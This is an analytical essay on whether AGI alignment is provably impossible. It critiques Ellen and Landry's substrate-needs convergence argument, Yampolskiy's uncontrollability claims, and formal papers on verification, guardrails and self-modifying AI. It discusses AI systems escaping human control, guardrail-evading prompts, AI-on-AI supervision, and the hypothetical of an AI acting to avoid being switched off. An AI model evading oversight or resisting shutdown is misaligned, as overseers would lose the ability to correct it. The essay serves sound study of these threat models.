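# Checking whether AGI alignment is solvable before working on it

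## The question, the people who raised it and what "solvable" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can act competently across most domains. Most technical work on its safety aims at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend. A few writers think researchers should first find out whether any AGI could stay safe to humans. If none could, these writers want researchers to give up the search for a safe design and work on preventing AGI.

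Remmelt Ellen has argued hardest for the proposal. He helps run AI Safety Camp (AISC), a part-time online programme in which small teams work on AI safety projects for a few months. Ellen believes no AGI could stay safe, and he credits the technical reasoning to his mentor Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, separately concluded that humans cannot fully control advanced AI.

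The main dates are these:

- 2020: Yampolskiy posts his paper on whether humans can control AI. The later journal version has the title *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*.
- Late 2022: Ellen starts a sequence of posts on the web forum LessWrong, *Why Not Try Build Safe AGI?*, pasted together from his one-to-one exchanges with safety researchers.
- 2 June 2023: Ellen publishes *The Control Problem*, the post that sets out his method and definitions.
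- November 2024: Ellen proposes an AISC project, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, to turn Landry's reasoning into a mathematical proof. The project takes its name from a toy model in which "hashiness" measures how thoroughly a function mixes its inputs.
- January to April 2025: The team works on the model, with Landry as supervisor and the researcher Anders Sandberg as research lead.

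That list still lacks a proof. Ellen conceded in the proposal that nobody had yet written a theorem in mathematical notation that derives the conclusion from empirically sound premises. Landry had his own formalisation, which mixed computer programs with what Ellen calls precise analytical language, but other researchers could not readily check it. In *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025), the team described its work as "a first, exploratory step" and was still asking whether the resources needed for control grow linearly, exponentially or in abrupt jumps as the system gets harder to steer.

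Hosting the project doesn't mean that AISC endorsed it, either. The same edition of the camp had teams studying the internals of language models, which Ellen wrote in the title of a 2022 post "does not and cannot contribute to long-term AGI safety".

### Solvable in what sense

Researchers who call alignment "solvable in principle" may be claiming very little. In *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, Ellen takes the phrase to mean that alignment is solved in at least one possible world, so a solution counts even if no human ever finds it. "Unsolvable in principle" then means that no such world exists, which is much harder to prove. An argument based on the laws of physics would not quite be enough, because it doesn't rule out worlds with different laws.

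Ellen isn't worried about that gap. In a later post, *Designing for perpetual control*, he treats long-tested physical laws as fixed and calls the remaining doubt a nitpick. This seems fair, because nobody should plan for human survival on the chance that energy turns out not to be conserved.

The word "impossible" has also caused trouble because it has two uses. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, as saying that it can refer to a mathematical proof from specified axioms or mean "I can't see any way to do that", and that he had only ever meant the second. Ellen is looking for impossibility in the first sense, a mathematical proof.

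### Ellen's three steps

The method in *The Control Problem* is proof by contradiction, applied to a physical machine:

1. Define "control", "general AI" and "to stay safe", so that each term corresponds to something people can observe.
2. State the rules that any such system must obey, either by definition or because they are empirically tested laws.
3. Reason step by step to see whether controlling an AGI contradicts its staying safe.

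Ellen takes the perpetual motion machine as her model. Inventors kept building new versions, and the question of whether one could work was settled only when physicists could say what the machine had to do and which law forbade it. The comparison also shows that, unlike in pure mathematics, a valid derivation is not enough. Even a flawless third step proves nothing about real machines if a rule in the second step is false, or if the definitions in the first step describe a machine that nobody intends to build.

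The answer therefore depends heavily on the definitions. Ellen wants them precise enough that terms don't change meaning partway through an argument, and broad enough to cover side effects that nobody monitors. He also wants them to leave out anything that can wait, such as whether AGI would honour everyone's preferences, because whether it would kill everyone comes first.

#### Control

Ellen adopts a definition under which one system controls another if it can influence the other so as to reach its target states. For an AGI, he breaks this into a loop of five operations. The system detects inputs through its sensors, models the environment from them, simulates how effects will spread, compares those effects with reference values relevant to human safety, and makes corrections through its actuators. Ellen grants that control is never complete, and asks whether the amount of control that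 is possible exceeds the amount that safety requires.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that "loss of control" in the AI literature usually means a failure of humans to constrain an AI, and that the literature often leaves "control" undefined. They propose that being in control means being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people could keep control of, say, their food supply without directly steering any AI.

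Ellen's controller keeps the AGI's physical effects within bounds, and it can be part of the AGI rather than a human. An AI that lets people switch it off meets one familiar standard of control. It may not meet Ellen's, because someone or something would also have to detect the harm early enough for switching it off to help.

Ellen then claims that every alignment method has to work as a control loop, so any limit on control is also a limit on alignment. A researcher who hopes to give an AI the right goal at the outset could reject the argument at this early step, because they think the essential work happens before any loop starts running. Ellen would reply that the AI still has to act on that goal in a noisy world, which it cannot do without tracking and correcting its effects.

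#### General AI

Ellen defines AGI as "self-sufficient learning machinery". "Machinery" means hard artificial parts that stay stable at the temperatures and pressures humans live in. "Learning" means that the machinery adjusts those parts to improve outcomes across many domains, and "self-sufficient" means that it needs no people to operate, maintain or reproduce them. A corporation that automated its whole chain of production, from the mines to the chip plants, would qualify. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Ellen wrote, did not qualify. He placed it in "a fuzzy gap" between narrow and general AI.

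Ellen's definition is much narrower than the usual meaning of AGI. Most researchers would use the term for a system that does better science than any human but relies on people to run its power stations and make its chips. His definition excludes that system, and a proof about his kind of AGI would not cover it without a further argument that such systems lead to self-sufficient ones. "Fully autonomous AI", the term he uses in *Designing for perpetual control*, is probably the better label.

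#### Staying safe

Many researchers would count an AI as safe, at least as far as extinction goes, if its preferences rule out killing everyone. Ellen distinguishes between a machine that steers its outputs away from killing us and one that does not in fact cause the deaths of all humans. Suppose an AGI values human survival above everything else and runs a worldwide network of chip plants. A by-product that none of its sensors measure builds up in the air for eighty years until people can no longer live in it. This AGI would count as safe based on its preferences, but not by Ellen's standard, because it caused everyone's death without aiming at any harm.

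His standard is low in one respect, since only extinction counts as failure. (In places he writes of the conditions needed for organic life in general, which would be stricter, but the formal definitions concern the human species.) It is very demanding in other respects, because it covers every side effect and every later version of the machine over the long term, which Ellen takes to be infinite in theory and "decades to centuries" in practice.

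In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution as building superintelligent agents that do not go rogue, and getting the main benefits of such agents. This does not require perpetual control, so a proof of Ellen's theorem would not rule out a solution in Carlsmith's sense.

### Four claims that sound alike

People use "AGI cannot be made safe" to mean at least four different claims. Let p(T) be the probability that an AGI, once it is running, has caused human extinction by time T.

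1. No perfect guarantee: no method can show that p(T) is zero.
2. Uncontainability: no method can soundly show that p(T) stays below some acceptable ceiling X over the long term.
3. Convergence: p(T) approaches 1 as T grows, whatever the design.
4. Not in time: nobody will have a working method before somebody builds AGI.

"Uncontainability" and "convergence" are Ellen's terms, and he and Landry assert both. Their case for convergence is that selection among the AGI's own parts would gradually remake the environment to suit machines. The sequence *Substrate Needs Convergence* concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

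Convergence is a prediction of what an AGI will do. It implies uncontainability, which is a limit on what people can know about the AGI, because no sound argument can establish a low risk when the true risk is close to 1. The reverse does not hold, since an AGI might happen to remain harmless forever even though nobody could show in advance that it would.

The absence of a perfect guarantee implies none of the other three. Suppose engineers can show that a certain AGI has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction in its first year, and that its error-checking halves this ceiling every year afterwards. The yearly ceilings add up to

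1/10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2/10,000,

so the total risk never passes 0.02 per cent, however long the machine runs. Suppose also that they can never get the figure down to zero, since stray radiation might always flip the wrong bit. No perfect guarantee exists for this AGI. But if society accepts a ceiling of 0.02 per cent, an adequate bound does exist, extinction is far from certain, and the engineers had their method before they switched the machine on.

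If the risk instead stays at 1 in 10,000 every year, the cumulative risk is about 1 per cent over a century and 50 per cent after some 7,000 years, and it keeps climbing towards certainty. Convergence over infinite time therefore follows from any danger whose yearly risk never drops below some fixed level above zero, whether or not AI is involved. A claim about "decades to centuries" is much more informative, but it requires an estimate of the yearly risk.

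Replies to Yampolskiy often distinguish between a perfect guarantee and an adequate one. In the forum thread *Is AI Alignment Impossible?*, one reader agreed that the kinds of control Yampolskiy describes may be impossible, but thought people might still build AI that makes the future much better than it would otherwise be.

### What Yudkowsky asked for, and what he disclaimed

In a 2006 passage that Ellen reproduces, Yudkowsky described what an impossibility proof would have to show. It could show that an AI has no way to copy itself to new machines, or rewrite itself in place, that lets people know its decision-making will stay stable, with a "bounded low cumulative failure probability" however often it changes itself. Or it could show that nobody can tie the AI's decisions, with the same low cumulative risk, to the consequences its programmers chose, "as represented within the AI's changing,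 inductive world-model".

Either result would be a form of uncontainability. "Bounded" and "cumulative" mean that the total must stay small however many rounds go by, as it did for the AGI with the halving risk but not for the AGI with the constant risk. Both of Yudkowsky's conditions, though, concern the AI's decisions and its picture of the world. The AGI with the unmeasured by-product could meet both, with stable decisions firmly tied to human survival as its world-model represents it, and people would still die of something missing from the model. Ellen and Landry are trying to prove a limit on physical effects, which is a different theorem from either of the two Yudkowsky had in mind.

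Yudkowsky has become far gloomier since 2006, but he does not belong to the impossibility camp, though readers sometimes take him for an ally of it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) listed the reasons he expects AGI to be lethal, but added that "No difficulty discussed here about AGI alignment is claimed by me to be impossible" if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He argues that they will have neither and must succeed on the first try that matters. He had leaned towards this "not in time" claim before, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, where he judged it more likely that the problem has a solution nobody will find soon enough than that it is beyond human ability.

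Whether anyone will solve alignment in time is a forecast, which can change. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. Neither change of mind bears on whether a machine that maintains and reproduces itself could stay safe for centuries.

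## Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) frames the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable, because anyone who could control that could also control weaker systems. This is a good reason to look for a solution there, but proving that the hardest case can't be controlled wouldn't prove the same of easier ones. Yampolskiy accepts that a program for playing noughts and crosses is "fully controllable", and he leaves the systems in between to future work.

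His case combines an argument of his own about what control means with a long survey of theorems from other fields.

### Four kinds of control

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2022 journal version, Yampolskiy imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!" What happens next depends on the kind of control:

- Explicit control: the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
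- Implicit control: the car pulls over at the first safe spot, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- Aligned control: the car works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Delegated control: the car doesn't wait for an order, and stops at the gym because it has calculated that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Each option on the list leaves more decisions to the machine than the one before it. Yampolskiy claims that none of the four guarantees people both control and safety, though he argues this mainly for the first and last.

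Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). If an AI is given the order "Disobey!" and obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. He distinguishes this from an order that is merely impossible, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, because here following the order breaks it.

The paradox shows that no machine can obey every order a person might give, but no human employee could either. A car that responds to "Disobey!" with an error message has harmed nobody and will still stop when the passenger wants it to. Designers can also leave self-contradictory orders out of the set of commands, just as a brake pedal gives the driver no way to tell the car to disobey.

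Yampolskiy argues against delegated control by criticizing an old proposal of Yudkowsky's, that an AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. He argues that this future humanity would be strangers to us, and that an AI serving them might have to replace or rewire the people alive now. They might even decide that having children is wrong and let the species die out. He adds that a useful adviser must have different values from ours, because one with exactly our values would be useless. This last argument fails because a doctor can want exactly what the patient wants and still know much more about how to get it.

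Yampolskiy spends only a few lines on implicit and aligned control, which he describes as intermediates that trade control against safety and guarantee neither. A commenter on Karl von Wendt and Ellen's LessWrong summary of the paper objected that addressing two extreme cases doesn't show that everything between them fails. The objection is right, since the car that stopped on the hard shoulder did what its passenger asked without causing a crash. Yampolskiy grants that a system at a good balance point could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". He replies that partial safety doesn't count when extinction is possible, but then he has only denied a perfect guarantee, and an adequate one could still be possible.

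He also poses a dilemma about malicious users. If an AI resists them, everyone else loses the freedom to direct it as they see fit, and if it doesn't, they can do terrible things with it. But many systems, such as bank vaults, open only for certain people. Their security isn't perfect, so the question is again how much risk is acceptable.

Linda Linsefors, who has also organised AI Safety Camp, told Ellen that the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper and understated the value of its survey of impossibility results. The survey is broad and includes, for example, a theorem that a classifier cannot equalise three natural measures of fairness across two groups unless it never errs or the groups have identical base rates. Results like that limit what "aligned with human values" can mean, but an AI can violate a fairness measure without causing any deaths. Rice's theorem and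 the Good Regulator theorem bear more directly on control.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property. The property has to concern what programs do rather than how their code is written, and some programs must have it while others lack it. Safety fits this description. The proof, applied to safety, goes like this:

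1. Suppose somebody has a universal safety checker. It reads the code of any program and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether that program would ever do harm.
2. Take an arbitrary program P. Write a new program Q that runs P in a sealed simulation, where P cannot affect anything, and then opens the floodgates of a dam.
3. If P runs forever, Q never reaches the floodgates, so Q is safe. If P halts, Q does harm.
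4. The checker's verdict on Q therefore reveals whether P halts.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every program P whether P halts, so a universal safety checker cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also describes a more direct counterexample, a model that contains a copy of the checker, runs it on its own code, and misbehaves exactly when the verdict is "aligned".

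The standard reply is that Rice's theorem only rules out a checker that gives a correct yes-or-no answer for every program. Engineers need to verify only the program they intend to run, and they can write it in a way that makes a proof feasible. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and engineers can refuse to run anything it doesn't approve.

In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C code behave as their specification requires. The proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. It also depended on having a precise specification, and nobody has one for "does no harm to humanity". A large neural network is also much harder to verify, because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. So Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verified AI, but seL4 is weak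 evidence that anyone can build it.

Yampolskiy accepts this reply in theory but doubts that safety-minded researchers will build an early AGI. About 10,000 people attend NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and perhaps 100 attend a safety workshop there, so he puts the chance at 1 per cent. If safety-minded researchers are ten times as productive as their colleagues, the
 chance rises to about 9 per cent, which leaves a 91 per cent chance of facing what he calls an arbitrary AI.

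"Arbitrary" means something different in Yampolskiy's estimate than in Rice's theorem, where the checker must work for every possible program. In the estimate, it describes a program whose builders neglected safety. That is still one particular program, and it may or may not be verifiable. Workshop attendance is also a poor guide to who will build AGI. The 91 per cent figure is a forecast that safe designs won't come first, and even if it is right, safe designs could still be possible.

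Melo and colleagues propose a method based on the standard reply. They start from a finite set of components and operations with proven properties, and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields infinitely many systems that are aligned by construction. They also require the AI to halt so that there is an output to judge.

For a simple network with inputs of L bits, alignment is then decidable by running all 2^L inputs and judging each output. This is impractical because even 300 bits, or about 40 characters of text, allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, in which a judge function examines each output as the network produces it and substitutes a harmless default if the output fails. An agent that runs the network in a loop might never finish, so they add a counter that forces the agent into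 a final state after a set number of steps.

They acknowledge that this makes alignment decidable without solving it. The filter works only as well as the judge function, and writing a function that recognises harm is a large part of the alignment problem. A machine that must stop after a fixed number of steps also differs greatly from Ellen's self-sufficient machinery, which would maintain itself for centuries.

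### The Good Regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and therefore cannot control one.

The theorem concerns the simplest of the best possible regulators, but people might survive with a mediocre one. It also uses "model" in a weak sense. The regulator's responses have to correspond to states of the system, but only in as much detail as it needs to choose a response. A thermostat meets this condition by turning the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, without any information about the weather or the walls.

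Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Yampolskiy also cites, is more informative because it is quantitative. Suppose 12 different disturbances can hit a system, the regulator has 3 possible responses, and under any one response each disturbance leads to a different outcome. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12/3 = 4. Control succeeds if all four of those outcomes are acceptable, but fails if only one is. With a superintelligence there would be vastly more disturbances, but there might also be many outcomes in which people stay alive, and Yampolskiy estimates neither number.

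He quotes another of Ashby's arguments, that a regulator that works by reacting to errors can never be 100 per cent efficient. The better it works, the smaller the errors become, and the less information it receives about what it must correct. Thermostats have the same limit and let the temperature vary by a degree or so, but they still keep a room warm enough.

### Formal papers from 2025 and 2026

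Three newer papers try to replace this borrowing with theorems about AI itself.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, assumes that an AI is flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large finite set of inputs. The AI counts as safe only if no input leads to catastrophe. Yao also assumes that greater misalignment never lowers the risk, and that society's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more capable. Yao derives five impossibility claims from these assumptions. Two concern finding and checking a safe system: safe behaviours occupy zero volume in the space of possible behaviours, and verifying safety is coNP-complete, even when some error is allowable. This means that an input that triggers harm can quickly prove a system unsafe, but no known method can quickly confirm the safety of every safe system. The other three claims are that disasters are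 too rare to learn from, that the rules of safety are too long for a network to store, and that training for capability generally works against safety.

Neither of the claims about finding and checking rules out building a safe system. Chip designers routinely verify circuits by solving coNP-complete problems, which they can do because their circuits are rarely the worst cases. People can also construct a solution even when the set of solutions has zero volume and random choice would not find one. For example, anyone can write down a fraction, even though fractions occupy zero length on the number line.

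Yao also argues more generally that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, yet teaching a rule safely would take examples that only a complete list could supply. The same reasoning would imply that nobody could train a network to recognise cats without first listing every possible picture of a cat. People do train such networks, so the argument works only against perfect recognition. Yao leaves open limiting capability, accepting some risk, or finding safety methods that don't check behaviour against a specification.

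In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, considers guardrails, the filters that block forbidden requests to a chatbot. He assumes that a guardrail accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. His main theorem is that for any such guardrail, some true statement about the forbidden prompts has no proof the guardrail can verify. He concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy.

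The proof uses statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer prints the prompt x". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts and only finitely many short programs, so for any n many of these statements are true. Suppose the checker could verify one for every n. A simple program could then search through prompts and proofs until it found a verified statement, then print its x. This program takes only about log₂ n bits plus a constant, which is less than n when n is large. It would therefore print an x that no program of n bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction, so beyond some n the checker cannot verify any of these true statements.

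The conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow. The unprovable truths concern how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail only has to determine whether the prompt is forbidden. A policy that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because the theorem still applies to its checker but no harmful prompt gets through. Such a policy would make the chatbot useless, but the theorem isn't about usefulness. Vassilev's practical evidence is better. He cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, and describes how ambiguous language defeats filters. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief. He still considers defence possible, since the proof gives attackers no method and defenders can keep adding newly discovered attacks to their policy.

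#### Checking a system that changes itself

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, comes closest to answering the standard reply to arguments from Rice's theorem. He grants that engineers can check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though in the worst case the search takes impossibly long. His main concern is whether the result still holds after the system rewrites itself.

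He represents self-modification as a computable rule that takes each program to its successor, whose behaviour depends only on the old program's behaviour. He assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and adds a technical condition on programs that never produce any output. Under these assumptions, he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will keep its safety status at the next step. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status under this rule", which some programs have and others lack.

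Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger conclusion: even if a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after the next change. This is false for some of the modification rules his theorem covers, including one he uses as an example. In that example, "safe" means giving an answer on every input, and the rule deletes every answer except the one for input 0. This rule makes every safe program unsafe, so a checker can predict "unsafe" every time without reading any code. The stronger conclusion holds for other rules. If the new version must run some arbitrary code to completion before it answers anything, predicting its safety again requires solving the halting problem.

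A system can be designed to permit only changes proved safe. It proposes each new version with a proof that the version is safe, and a small, fixed checker checks the proof line by line. If any line fails, the old version stays. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking a finished one is mechanical and always ends. If the first version is safe and the checker accepts only valid proofs, every later version is safe too. The rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem's central assumption fails.

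Gumbau Mezquita concedes this for systems limited to a small set of permitted changes. He is more sceptical about systems that must supply proofs, because he thinks there is no general guarantee that re-certification will be correct. But the design only needs a checker that never approves an unsafe change, even if it rejects many safe ones.

Requiring proof still has considerable drawbacks. Nobody will be able to find a proof for many real improvements. The checker must either stay fixed or be replaced on outside authority, because Gödel showed that no consistent formal system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Somebody also has to define "safe" mathematically in a way that covers effects in the physical world, which are the effects that worry Ellen and Landry.

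Gumbau Mezquita says his result shows that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. This is partly a matter of definition, since he doesn't call a system general if it gives up unrestricted self-modification. Even an AI that did better science than any human would count as narrow if it changed itself only with a proof.

He also argues against using one AGI to supervise another. A weaker supervisor can monitor only part of what the system does, and a supervisor strong enough to monitor everything would need its own supervisor. For any checker that tests finitely many cases, he constructs a system that behaves well in exactly those cases and badly in all others. The construction is valid, but it requires a system tailored to the cases the checker doesn't test. He accepts that whether a real AI ever misbehaves in such untested cases is an empirical question.

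#### Kwa's objection

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa objected to such results in general in a forum exchange with Ellen. He expected Landry and Sandberg's work to produce something like the Good Regulator theorem or Rice's theorem, with premises too strong for the result to be more than slightly relevant to AI. He thought the same of the average item on Yampolskiy's list. Ellen replied that both theorems are useful and show at least some limits to control.

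Both can be right, since a theorem can set a real limit that engineers don't need to exceed. Kwa's objection applies to Rice's theorem, which concerns deciding whether every possible program has a given property, and to Yao's worst-case standard of safety. It also applies to Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, which assumes a modification rule that a careful designer would avoid. Vassilev's paper has a different fault, because its theorem and conclusion are about different things.

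### What Yampolskiy recommends

At the end of *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy compares his findings with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which didn't make mathematicians give up. He calls for more people and funding in safety research, and writes that making AI safer in proportion to the effort is "a lot better than doing nothing". This is hard to reconcile with his claim that there is no partial safety when the risk is extinction. He also wants people to consider moratoriums and partial bans, and to investigate using collections of powerful but narrow AIs instead of a single general one.

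In 2026 Yampolskiy has mostly argued publicly against building superintelligence. The headline of a June interview, VladTV's *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*, attributes that estimate to him. No such number follows from his theorems, because a proof that nobody can guarantee safety doesn't establish how likely a disaster is. In September he told Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification (2026), that if everyone agreed with him, "We would not build general superintelligence." He said people would instead get the economic and scientific benefits from narrow systems, such as ones that cure specific diseases. When Hagens asked whether humanity could stop at simpler tools, Yampolskiy replied that "Not doing things is very easy."

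## Ellen and Landry's argument that AGI would become lethal whatever its goals

Yampolskiy doubts that people could control a superintelligence. Landry's argument would apply even to an AGI that wanted to look after people and was very good at it. Ellen calls the process it describes substrate-needs convergence. ("Substrate" means the physical material of a system, such as silicon and metal for machines or living tissue for humans.)

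Will Petillo set the argument out in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit. Petillo defends it only as plausible, whereas Ellen and Landry consider it proven. With some of the steps merged, it goes like this:

1. A self-sufficient AGI is a changing population of parts, because it keeps learning new code and replacing worn-out hardware.
2. Controlling the effects of those parts takes five operations (sensing, modelling, simulating, comparing and correcting). Each has limits, so some effects go uncorrected.
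3. Some uncorrected effects happen to help the parts that caused them to last longer or multiply.
4. Those parts become more common, whatever the AGI as a whole is trying to do.
5. Holding this process back indefinitely takes more control than any system can have.
6. The conditions that suit artificial parts are lethal to humans.
7. Once the machines no longer depend on people, nothing except their own control system holds the process back.

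The conclusion is that AGI eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans, even if its builders gave it exactly the right goals.

Ellen agrees with several readers that the main crux is the claim that control must fall short. Petillo wrote that proving it was beyond the scope of his summary. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen instead asked for patience, saying people first had to understand the structure of the argument.

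### Where control loses track of effects

Ellen gives reasons to expect gaps in each of the five operations:

- Sensing: sensors sample very little of the environment, and differences too small to measure can grow into large ones.
- Modelling: a model has to fit inside the machine, so it leaves things out. It also can't include code that the AGI will learn from inputs it hasn't received yet.
- Simulating: some processes have no shortcut, and the only way to find out what they do is to run every step.
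- Comparing: the AGI has to weigh many different kinds of effects against each other, by a standard that somebody must choose.
- Correcting: every correction comes after a delay, and local equipment may not reach effects that have already spread.

He adds that the gaps compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each operation handles 90 per cent of harmful effects properly, so that all five together handle 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. But a control loop repeats. If a harmful effect persists, and each pass has an independent 59 per cent chance of catching it, the chance that it escapes ten passes is about 0.01 per cent. Repetition doesn't help against an effect that no sensor registers, so Ellen and Landry's argument depends on there being harmful effects that the loop keeps missing.

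Petillo explains the problem with two examples from physics. The atoms in a gas move chaotically, but their motions average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit each other, small errors in a prediction grow exponentially. If an error doubles every month, it takes about 40 months to grow from one part in a trillion to the size of the thing being predicted. Petillo thinks control is much harder if the world is more like the three bodies than the gas.

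Yet engineers can often control what they can't predict far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope circles an unstable point in the combined gravity of the Sun and the Earth, and would drift away if left alone. Its operators keep it there with small thruster burns, scheduled about every three weeks, so they only need a forecast that is good until the next burn. But they know exactly what to measure, and an AGI looking after a whole planet might not.

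### Selection without a plan

Suppose an AGI runs thousands of chip plants, and the ventilation software in each one keeps learning. At one plant, the software happens to leave the surrounding air slightly drier and poorer in oxygen, so metal parts corrode more slowly. That plant breaks down less often, so the AGI copies its settings to the others. After many rounds of this, the air has changed a lot. No part of the AGI planned this, and nobody inspecting its goals would have found anything wrong.

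Substrate-needs convergence involves no plan, unlike instrumental convergence, the more familiar argument that an AI with almost any goal will plan to acquire resources and avoid being switched off because both help it reach the goal. Alignment could in principle prevent such plans by giving the AI a goal they don't serve. Ellen compares substrate-needs convergence to the evolution of feathers, since the small dinosaurs whose hair-like projections became feathers had no motive to grow them.

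His other comparison is with *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reproduces inside the cat. The rat's far greater intelligence doesn't save it. Ellen thinks the situation would be worse with AGI, because a variant that spreads through the machinery may benefit the machinery. The safety controls that people built in would then be a burden on the machinery, and selection would tend to remove them.

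A simple formula from population genetics makes the disagreement easier to see. Let a variant have a copying advantage s in each round, and let the AGI find and remove a fraction d of its copies per round. While the variant is rare, its numbers relative to ordinary parts change each round by a factor of

(1 + s)(1 − d).

A variant with a 1 per cent advantage grows from one part in a million to half the population in about 1,400 rounds if the AGI removes none of its copies. At one round a month, that takes about 116 years, which makes Ellen's "decades to centuries" look possible. But if the AGI removes just 2 per cent of the variant's copies each round, the variant dwindles. Even a variant with a 50 per cent advantage dwindles if the AGI removes more than a third of its copies each round. So Ellen and Landry have to show that some harmful variants will always escape detection almost completely,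 because constant selection isn't enough to make a variant spread.

### Can correction keep up?

Kwa asked why failures would build up at all. He pointed out that semiconductor factories are full of automated systems, but their failures don't build up to the point of killing everyone in the factory, because people and machines notice errors and correct them.

Ellen replied that a factory fixes defective chips because it can't survive without good ones, and fixes leaks that poison workers because it needs those workers and the wider economy of people who supply its parts and energy. An AGI that maintained itself would still have to fix its defective chips, but it could poison everyone and keep running. This answers the factory example well, because it shows that an important outside pressure would disappear. It doesn't show that an AGI built to care about people would fail to protect them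 without that pressure.

Another reader objected under Petillo's post that people run many complicated systems with very low failure rates by keeping spare capacity and backups. Someone replied that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, citing the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight after two earlier crashes had put the company under close scrutiny. Control does fail that way, but regulators then grounded similar planes until inspectors had checked them, and flying remains very safe. People would have no chance to learn from an error that killed everyone. Still, the example is only evidence against a perfect guarantee, not evidence that errors accumulate until the whole system fails.

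Lucius Bushnaq, an AI safety researcher and former AISC participant, discussed the argument with Ellen at length and was not convinced. As Ellen recalls it, Bushnaq thought a superintelligence would be powerful enough to control any of its effects that evolution could select. Ellen answers that more intelligence requires more components, and that the possible interactions between components grow faster than their number. Ten components form 45 pairs and a thousand form almost 500,000, not counting larger groups or anything in the environment.

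The count is right, but engineers don't have to track every possible interaction. They can prevent most of them, as they do in chips with billions of transistors. They can also monitor outcomes instead of causes. An oxygen sensor will detect a fall in oxygen whichever of the 500,000 pairs caused it. Ellen considers this kind of example misleading, because temperature and pressure are easy to measure and humans also depend on countless subtler conditions. He may be right, but people would normally fall ill before they died out, so an AGI that monitored human health would have a warning even when it didn't know the cause.

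#### Error-correcting codes

Natural selection needs variation, and one reader suggested that an AGI could remove it. Engineers routinely store several copies of a message, or add check digits, so that a machine can detect and repair damage. Take three copies, each wrong 1 per cent of the time independently, and let the majority decide. The result is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

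or about 0.03 per cent. Five copies bring this down to about 0.001 per cent, and more copies reduce it further.

The calculation fails if the copies tend to go wrong together. Suppose each copy is still wrong 1 per cent of the time, but a tenth of those errors come from a shared fault that affects every copy at once. Three copies then give the wrong answer about 0.12 per cent of the time, and adding more copies cannot bring the rate below 0.1 per cent. If all the errors are shared, voting leaves the rate at 1 per cent. A misunderstanding built into the original design would be a shared error, because every copy would preserve it.

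Ellen accepts that error-correcting codes work very well for flipped bits. He doubts that the same methods extend to viruses, to the false statements that neural networks produce, or to the combined effects of an automated economy, where nobody has a correct original to compare with. An AGI also has to learn, so it can't treat every change as damage. Any check removes the variants it can detect, so the ones it can't detect are left to spread.

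The reader who suggested the codes proposed something narrower, where one AI supervises all the others and only its high-level goal of preventing runaway selection has to stay unchanged. That seems much more achievable than keeping a whole civilisation of machines unchanged. But unless the supervisor can also catch outbreaks after they start, it fails if a self-replicating part gets past it even once.

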